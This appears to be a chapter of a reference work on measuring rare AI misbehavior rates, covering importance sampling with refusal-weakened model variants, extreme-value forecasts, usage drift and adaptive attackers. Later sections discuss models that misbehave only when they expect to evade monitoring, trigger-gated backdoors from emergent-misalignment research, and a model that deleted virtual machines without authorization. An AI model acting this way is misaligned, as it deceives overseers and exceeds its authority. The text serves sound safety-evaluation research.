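Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to each of five small open models, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

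Grader errors could account for some of this increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The researchers acknowledge that graders make mistakes, but counting requests with at least one flagged answer is especially sensitive to them.

They estimate such small probabilities with importance sampling, which this reference used earlier to convert results from a test's mix of situations to the mix in real use. Here the situation stays fixed and the weights apply to the answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton with formalizing the problem for language models. Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to random inputs to estimate how often a model's most likely next word would be a particular one.

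Angell and colleagues first make an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it while the model writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. They then draw answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the original model's probability of writing that exact answer divided by the altered model's. With k answers, the estimate is

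probability of harm ≈ (1/k) × (sum of the likelihood ratios of the harmful answers)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the alteration makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. The altered model then gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, or about 100 times in 500 attempts. Each of these counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 attempts from the original model, the evaluator would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

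A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but the original model might almost never write them. The researchers therefore adjust the strength, mix in some of the original model's word choices, and can let the original model write the rest of the answer after the first few words. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests.

In their tests, the method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also estimated rates of sycophancy and made-up facts in two of the models, using 20 leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

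These tests support the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. The researchers left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, since they had nothing to compare the estimate with. But they also report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm.

### When the weights go wrong

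The overlap requirement applies here too, so the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original model can. Mixing in the original model guarantees this in principle, but a possible answer can still be too unlikely to appear in 500 attempts. For example, the original model might fail in two equally common ways, by complying bluntly and by hiding the harmful advice in a story. If the alteration makes blunt compliance far more common and the stories far rarer, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. The evaluator gets no warning because the sampled answers all have similar weights.

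*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It gets worse in long answers because the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the original model is 5% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000, and that one answer can outweigh everything else in the sample.

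False alarms also distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. In the example above, a harmful answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. But the altered model is less likely than the original to write an ordinary refusal, so a refusal that the grader wrongly flags counts as at least one whole failure. One such mistake in 500 attempts would add at least 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times the true probability.

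An independent comparison was less favorable to Angell and colleagues' method. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), who were promoting a rival method, tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples each. For three categories of harmful request, the average estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. But in two of the three categories, the altered model, which was meant to give harmful answers more often than the original, gave them less often than the original had in 10,000 ordinary samples. The result therefore probably reflects how hard the method is to set up more than how well it can perform.

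The Weighted Ensemble method samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. It copies answers in thinly populated groups, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. In a test on toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and estimates from separate runs still varied by more than the probability itself.

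Sampling from the original model also helps when definitions change. Liu and colleagues reused samples collected for one definition of toxicity to test a broader one, under which toxic stories were nearly seven times as common. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because its altered model had concentrated on the narrower kind of story. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble stayed within about 2% of the broader rate. A company using Angell and colleagues' method would therefore have to keep rebuilding its altered models if it often revised its content rules.

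Yang and colleagues have tested much rarer events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. They train the model's weights using a score that tends to rise as the event gets closer, so they need no starting examples of the event. For one family of events, based on which tokens appear in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a very small model, about 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. However, whether a certain token appears is much easier to define and score than whether a model is deceiving someone.

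All these methods need access to the model's internals or its word probabilities, so a developer can use them on its own models but outsiders mostly can't. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before responding. For agents, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

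### From one request to a usage rate

Two nearly identical requests can have very different probabilities of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for one request, but 19% for one of the rewrites. The researchers also checked directly by drawing 100 ordinary samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B. In a set of original requests, 11% got a harmful answer, compared with 61% when the researchers used the rewrite with the highest estimate.

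A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the marginal rate, which averages over all the wordings that people use. An evaluator could estimate that rate by drawing one answer from the altered model for each of 100,000 real prefixes and weighting each answer by its likelihood ratio. This would reduce the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which prefixes were sampled. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for realistic everyday prompts to future work.

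### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a test how likely a model is to show a rare behavior on the worst query in a much larger deployment. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the behavior. They then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value among, say, 100 times as many queries.

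The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century. The theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, a transformed version of the elicitation probability should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. If we write each probability as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in queries then moves the exponent closer to zero by the same proportion.

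For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. The test would probably contain no failures, but by this forecast a larger deployment will include queries that fail about one time in 60.

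Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model being tested would write one particular harmful sentence, not the probability of any harmful answer.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts that missed by more than tenfold must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. About 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

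They also forecast what share of queries would have an elicitation probability above a set level, which is closer to a behavior rate. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information, forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts rely on the test queries and future queries coming from the same distribution. This holds in the experiments because the researchers split one set of generated queries into a test set and a simulated deployment. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest building the test set from earlier usage or a small trial release. But they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it.

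Real traffic may violate the assumption even if usage never changes. All the test queries about a substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so the riskiest ones were probably extreme examples of the same kind of query. A chatbot's traffic mixes very different kinds of query. In the invented chatbot, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 37% chance of including none from a distressed user. The line would then reflect only how coding help and everyday questions go wrong, and extending it would reveal little about the context that produces most of the failures. A larger test set is less likely to miss any particular context, but it may still miss rarer ones.

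Angell and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk for 30% of their rewritten requests, and those estimates accurately forecast the worst risks among the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, and both contained rewrites of the same original requests.

### The contexts that all of them miss

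Each method improves on plain sampling for a different kind of rarity, and each depends on something the evaluator already has.

| Method | What it helps to measure | What the evaluator needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Larger uniform sample | Anything in the sampled traffic, with error shrinking slowly | Traffic, and a grader or audit that recognizes the failure |
| Stratified sampling | Failures concentrated in a rare context | A way to find that context, and its usage weight |
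| Importance sampling of outputs | Rare answers to a known prompt | The model's internals, and an alteration that produces the same failures |
| Extreme-value forecast | Rare, high-risk queries of a familiar kind | Elicitation probabilities for a representative set of queries |

A developer worried about a known rare context would do best to start with stratified sampling, because it is the simplest method to check. Importance sampling is more useful when the prompt itself is known and the stakes justify building an altered model. Extreme-value forecasts are too imprecise to serve as behavior rates, but developers can use them as a warning that a behavior absent from a test will appear at a larger scale.

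None of these methods helps with a context that is missing from the evaluator's material. If a kind of conversation never appears in a uniform sample of 100,000, it could still make up as much as 3 per 100,000 of use, by the rule of three. A model that always failed there could add as many as 3 cases per 100,000 to the marginal rate, nearly doubling the invented chatbot's 3.4. Only sampling more traffic reduces this uncertainty, not altering the model or drawing more responses from contexts already on the list. Even then, more traffic helps only with contexts that past users have already brought to the model. Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling and importance sampling would be insufficient if a new model's abilities or tools create risks that old prefixes don't bring out.

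## Changing usage and situations without precedent

A usage-weighted rate describes the traffic an evaluator sampled, but a developer usually wants to know about future traffic. If people start using the model differently, the marginal rate can change even though the model hasn't. This *usage drift* has been large since 2024.

### How use has changed

The share of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT that concerned work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, as Gizmodo reported from OpenAI's usage study. The number of work messages more than tripled over that year, but other messages grew eightfold. Most of the growth in non-work use came from existing users, so a developer could not have avoided this drift by studying a fixed group of people. The work share continued to decline through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

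Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% over roughly the same year, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Some of this work probably moved to other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, and says it therefore likely underrepresents business and technical uses.

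The changes on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, have been less steady. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked them through 2025, and the next report in the series, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), added figures for February 2026.

| Kind of use | Share of Claude.ai conversations |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding | 40% (March 2025), 34% (November 2025), 35% (February 2026) |
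| Teaching and education tasks | 9% (January 2025), 15% (November 2025) |
| Directive use, in which Claude completes a task with little back-and-forth | 27% (January 2025), 39% (August 2025), 32% (November 2025) |
| Personal use | 35% (November 2025), 42% (February 2026) |
| Coursework | 19% (November 2025), 12% (February 2026) |

Extrapolating the January-to-August trend in directive use would have given about 44% for November, but the actual figure was 32%. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have led people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Coursework fell at least partly because students in some countries were on winter break in February. New sign-ups also brought in more casual users.

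Use also changes from day to day. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, while each earlier report used a single seven-day sample. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business emails and slide decks to emotional support and medical questions. An evaluator who replayed only weekday conversations would therefore give too little weight to emotional support, where some of the most worrying misbehavior occurs.

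The larger change is from chat to agents. A year before that report, most use of Claude was conversational, but long agentic tasks make up a growing share. By May 2026, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, had enough use for Anthropic to sample 1.2 million sessions from three weeks, The Decoder reported. In a separate study of coding agents, Anthropic found that the estimated value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026.

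A list of topics can miss this change. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. If people moved their blog writing from chat and Cowork to Claude Code, the usage weight of "writing blog posts" would stay the same, but Claude would make far more of the decisions without anyone correcting it as it worked.

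### Moving use between known contexts

The simplest kind of drift changes only the weights. Suppose that long conversations with distressed users grow from 0.1% to 1% of the invented chatbot's responses, and everyday questions shrink from 39.9% to 39%. With the conditional rates unchanged at 1, 2 and 2,000 per 100,000, the marginal rate becomes

0.60 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 21.4 per 100,000

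The rate was 3.4 before and has risen more than sixfold because less than 1% of use changed. The model's behavior has not changed.

There is a limit on how much such a shift can change the rate. Since the weights must add up to 1, every increase in one context's weight requires an equal decrease elsewhere. Call the sum of all the increases T. This is the share of use that moved, and statisticians call it the *total variation distance* between the old mix and the new one. In the worst case, all of this use leaves the context with the lowest conditional rate and enters the one with the highest. So

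change in marginal rate ≤ T × (highest conditional rate − lowest conditional rate)

The same limit applies when the rate falls. In the example, T is 0.009 and the conditional rates range from 1 to 2,000 per 100,000, so the limit is 0.009 × 1,999, or 17.99 per 100,000. The actual change, 17.98, is close to the limit because usage moved from a context with almost the lowest rate to the one with the highest.

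The limit is usually much looser than that. Between November 2025 and February 2026, at least 7% of Claude.ai use shifted among work, personal use and coursework. If 7% of the invented chatbot's use moved, the limit would be 140 per 100,000, about 40 times the current marginal rate. But if that 7% all moved from coding to everyday questions, the rate would rise by only 0.07 per 100,000. A developer therefore learns very little from the total amount of drift without knowing its direction. Watching the few contexts with high conditional rates is more useful.

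The formula also assumes that the conditional rates stay fixed. This assumption is doubtful for broad categories, as it is with Kitagawa's method, because T does not capture shifts within them.

### Variation within one model's deployment

Williams and colleagues compared how much the rate of each misbehavior varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next, measuring both as multiplicative factors. The median week-to-week variation was larger than the median change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger.

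Before-and-after comparisons need care because a developer who compares the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the release.

But the finding doesn't show that changes in use caused most of the variation. During these deployments, OpenAI updated its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments, either of which could change how often a model misbehaves. Chance may also have contributed. The study's 200,000 GPT-5 conversations covered about 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from that sample, unsafe responses about self-harm, which GPT-5 gave 5.6 times per 100,000, would have appeared less than once in an average week. The measured rate would then jump between zero and several times the average by chance alone.

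A developer could separate these causes by replaying each week's conversations with one fixed model and system prompt. Any remaining variation beyond sampling error would come from the conversations.

### The rise in disempowerment potential

Drift is also hard to separate from changes in the model in the longest published series on a harmful behavior. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment potential mostly covers one week, but they also graded conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

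All six of the topics with the highest rates became more common, which explains part of the increase. The rates within those topics also rose, so in the terms of Kitagawa's method, the weights and the conditional rates both contributed.

The conditional rates rose most sharply at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which might suggest that newer models behave worse. However, the increase was spread over several months, and a change in the model should have an effect as soon as people switch to it. Signs of vulnerability in users also increased substantially, perhaps because people became more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles or because more vulnerable people started rating conversations.

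Better models could have produced some of the increase by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 100 ratings include 50 complaints about wrong answers and three conversations with disempowerment potential. If a new model halves the wrong answers and nothing else changes, there are 75 ratings, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 4%.

Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause, and the data don't support doing so. Anthropic could narrow down the possibilities by replaying the rated conversations from 2024 with a 2025 model and those from 2025 with a 2024 model. If the newer model had higher rates on both sets, that would suggest that the change came from the model. If both models had higher rates on the newer conversations, that would suggest that it came from the users. The replay wouldn't fully separate the two, because each conversation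 also contains earlier responses from the original model.

The researchers also found that high-risk topics tended to have higher disempowerment rates in months when they were more popular. If weights and conditional rates rise together, a forecast that holds the conditional rates fixed will be too low. For example, if distressed users grew to 1% of the invented chatbot's use and their conditional rate also rose by half, the marginal rate would be 31.4 per 100,000 instead of 21.4.

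### Contexts that past traffic lacks

When usage changes, an evaluator who has measured each conditional rate can fairly easily recalculate the average with new weights. But a context that has never occurred has no measured conditional rate to put into the formula. If it grows to 1% of use, it could add anything from zero to 1,000 cases per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues list several ways usage can change, including new applications, world events and new tools from other companies. For example, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making and analyzing media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. The GPT-5 replay study left out every conversation with a file attached, so its rates are weak evidence about how a model behaves when people upload photographs of their classmates and ask it to edit them.

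How often new contexts appear depends on how finely the analyst divides up use. Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample, which suggests that most changes in usage only shift the weights on existing contexts. But these tasks come from a standard list of what people do in their jobs. An agent that answers customers' emails unsupervised falls under a task that has been on the list for decades, even if no model has worked that way before.

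Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat replays were least accurate for agentic work. A developer is likely to have similar trouble using today's traffic to predict behavior in a product that doesn't exist yet.

### Users and attackers who adapt

Use can also change because of the model itself. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named and studied this effect, in which predictions influence what they are meant to predict. For example, a traffic app that recommends an empty road can fill it with cars. The data a model receives then depend on the model, so a test on data from before its release can mislead even if the sample is perfect.

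For a behavior rate, each weight depends on which model people are using. Write wᵢ(X) for the weight of context i when people use model X, and rᵢ(X) for X's conditional rate there. The rate after release is the sum of wᵢ(X) × rᵢ(X), but a replay of the old model Y's traffic estimates the sum of wᵢ(Y) × rᵢ(X). The difference is

sum of [wᵢ(X) − wᵢ(Y)] × rᵢ(X)

Sampling more of Y's traffic doesn't reduce this error, because none of those conversations come from people who have reacted to X.

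Ordinary users adjust gradually. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. The real-world rates in the GPT-5.4 replay study came from the second and third weeks after the model's release, so the comparison covered only the early part of any adjustment. The modest error that Williams and colleagues attributed to old prefixes might have been larger after six months.

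Some of this adaptation probably reduces failures. In *Learning curves*, Claude judged conversations successful about five percentage points more often when the user had signed up at least six months earlier, and about three points more often among people doing the same task. These users may have learned which requests work. But people for whom Claude worked badly may also have left, which would produce the same gap even if no one had learned anything.

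Attackers adapt by looking for contexts where the model's conditional rate of harmful behavior is high. Suppose a trick makes a model give harmful help half the time, and one message in a billion uses it. The trick contributes 0.00005 cases of harmful help per 100,000 messages. If someone publishes it and its share grows to one message in 100,000, it contributes 0.5 cases, which is 10,000 times as many. After the developer fixes the problem, attackers look for another trick, and the old weights again predict poorly what they will send.

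Retraining on the latest data may or may not settle this contest. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is how far the data shift for a given change in the model. The loss function is the measure of error that training minimizes; γ is how strongly it curves, and β is how fast its slope can change. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to each new version, but it may never settle if they react more strongly. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because their loss functions lack the simple bowl shape it requires. It is still a useful warning, because attackers react about as strongly as anyone can.

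### Opportunities that have never arisen

The most serious objection to relying on past traffic is that it doesn't show whether a model would commit acts it has had no chance to commit. A chatbot that suggests recipes can't disable a data center's monitoring or copy itself to another company's servers, so its rate for both acts will be zero whether or not it would commit them if it could.

Suppose one conversation in 10 million offers a real opportunity for some catastrophic act. A developer wants to know whether its model would always refrain or would take 90% of such opportunities. A sample of a million conversations contains 0.1 opportunities on average, so even the dangerous model would produce a sample with no catastrophic acts about 91% of the time. Such a sample therefore raises the odds that the model is safe by only about 9%. If the developer then gives the model a job where one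 task in 1,000 offers the opportunity, the dangerous model will commit the act 90 times per 100,000 tasks.

If the dangerous model acts whenever it can, more data would solve this version of the problem. A hundred million conversations would contain about ten opportunities, and the model would almost certainly take at least one. But if it acts only when it expects to succeed, and the developer monitors the traffic well, it may never act in any sample. Both models would then be equally likely to produce a clean result, however much traffic the developer samples.

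In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an input safe if the model has no real option of successfully going rogue on it, and dangerous if it does. Developers can study mistakes on safe inputs and try again, but a mistake on a dangerous input may be impossible to undo. The model's good behavior therefore has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones without a full test beforehand. Almost all the traffic companies have measured so far consists of safe inputs in this sense.

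One reply is that a model's everyday tendencies are likely to carry over to high-stakes situations. The same trained model handles both recipes and data centers, so it would be odd if it were scrupulously honest in many small matters but treacherous in large ones. Ordinary work also includes small versions of grave acts, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized cleanup of three virtual machines. Such incidents can show that a model may exceed its authority before anyone gives it control of a power station.

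Some experimental evidence supports both sides. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. This suggests that a model's tendencies are linked, so a serious fault may well show up somewhere in everyday use. But when the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, the wider misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger. A sample of traffic without the trigger would have missed it.

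The agreement between everyday chats and Petri's stress tests also seems to support the idea that rates carry over to new situations, though it may reflect only common failures. The WildChat forecasts were inaccurate for agentic work, which is evidence against carry-over, and moving from chatting to using tools is a small change compared with starting to run a company's servers.

Low usage-weighted rates are much better evidence against a disaster caused by carelessness than against one caused by deliberate deception. A careless model is also careless on ordinary tasks, so its record there is good evidence of how it would handle important ones. But a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it has no reason to do so on ordinary tasks, where the gains are small and someone may be watching.

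A developer could partly test this by sorting agent tasks by how much damage the agent could do, from reading files to controlling live systems, and comparing the rate of misbehavior at each level. If the rate rises with the agent's power, a low average over everyday tasks is misleading. If the rate stays flat, that is moderately reassuring about carelessness, but a model that would misbehave only given a better opportunity could produce the same result.

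This matters more as people supervise agents less closely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were running for about six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Opportunities that were rare in last year's traffic, such as an hour of unwatched access to a company's code, are becoming routine.

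### What developers can do about drift

The easiest remedy is to sample more recent traffic. Williams and colleagues chose a wide window for broader coverage, but later concluded that the most recent data might have been better. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11 to January 31, which includes the winter holidays, and the GPT-5.4 traffic they were forecasting began nearly six weeks later. A recent window should cover whole weeks so that weekends are weighted correctly. It still won't reflect an exam season or a tax deadline that falls after the release, and the same weeks of the previous year may be a better guide to those periods.

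A developer can also take the weights and the conditional rates from different periods. Measuring a conditional rate for distressed users takes many conversations, so the developer might pool a year of conversations. A few recent days of data from a busy product are enough to measure distressed users' share of use. This works if distressed users behave much as they did a year ago.

For changes that haven't happened yet, the developer can calculate the marginal rate under several plausible usage mixes. The table shows these rates for the invented chatbot, per 100,000 responses.

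| Scenario | Coding | Everyday questions | Distressed users | New agent tasks | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.4 |
| Much of the coding moves to another product | 30% | 69.8% | 0.175% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Distressed users become ten times as common | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0% | 21.4 |
| Agent tasks grow to 5% of use | 57% | 37.9% | 0.095% | 5% | 3.2 if they never fail, 8.2 if one in 1,000 does |

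The coding scenario resembles what has happened on Claude.ai, where coding has been moving to other Anthropic products. The chatbot's rate rises by about half because the departing coding responses rarely went wrong and had kept the average down. If nothing else changes, the number of cases falls by about 13%, though anyone who saw only the rate would think that things had got worse.

Choosing the scenarios takes judgment, and a developer might be tempted to leave out those that would embarrass it. If the developer published its conditional rates and defined each context type, outsiders could check its choices and apply their own weights. A charity whose users are half in distress and half asking everyday questions would calculate a rate of 1,001 per 100,000 for the invented chatbot, and would probably choose a different chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish regular usage data, so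 outsiders could also update the marginal rate as use changes.

This works only if the published usage categories match those for misbehavior, and at present they mostly don't. The charity's distressed users may also differ from the chatbot's, so the charity should treat its 1,001 as a first estimate and test a sample of its own conversations. Publishing rates for every context could help attackers find weak spots, but a developer could withhold the few rates most useful to them.

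None of this supplies a conditional rate for a context that doesn't exist yet. For that, a developer needs stress tests in which the model has, or appears to have, the new tools and powers. These tests can show that a model will misuse its access, and a single clear case may be enough to delay a release. As with any stress test, good behavior is weaker evidence than misuse, and the failure rates shouldn't be entered directly into the scenario table.

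A developer also has some control over which contexts occur. Microsoft capped the length of Bing sessions, which reduced the weight of long sessions to zero. A company can similarly withhold access from powerful agents until it has better evidence. It might let an agent read files, then change code that a person reviews, then run low-stakes systems on its own, measuring misbehavior at each stage before moving to the next. Each stage produces real traffic for a context that previously had none. This should catch a careless model while its mistakes still do little harm, but it offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it has enough power for misbehavior to succeed.
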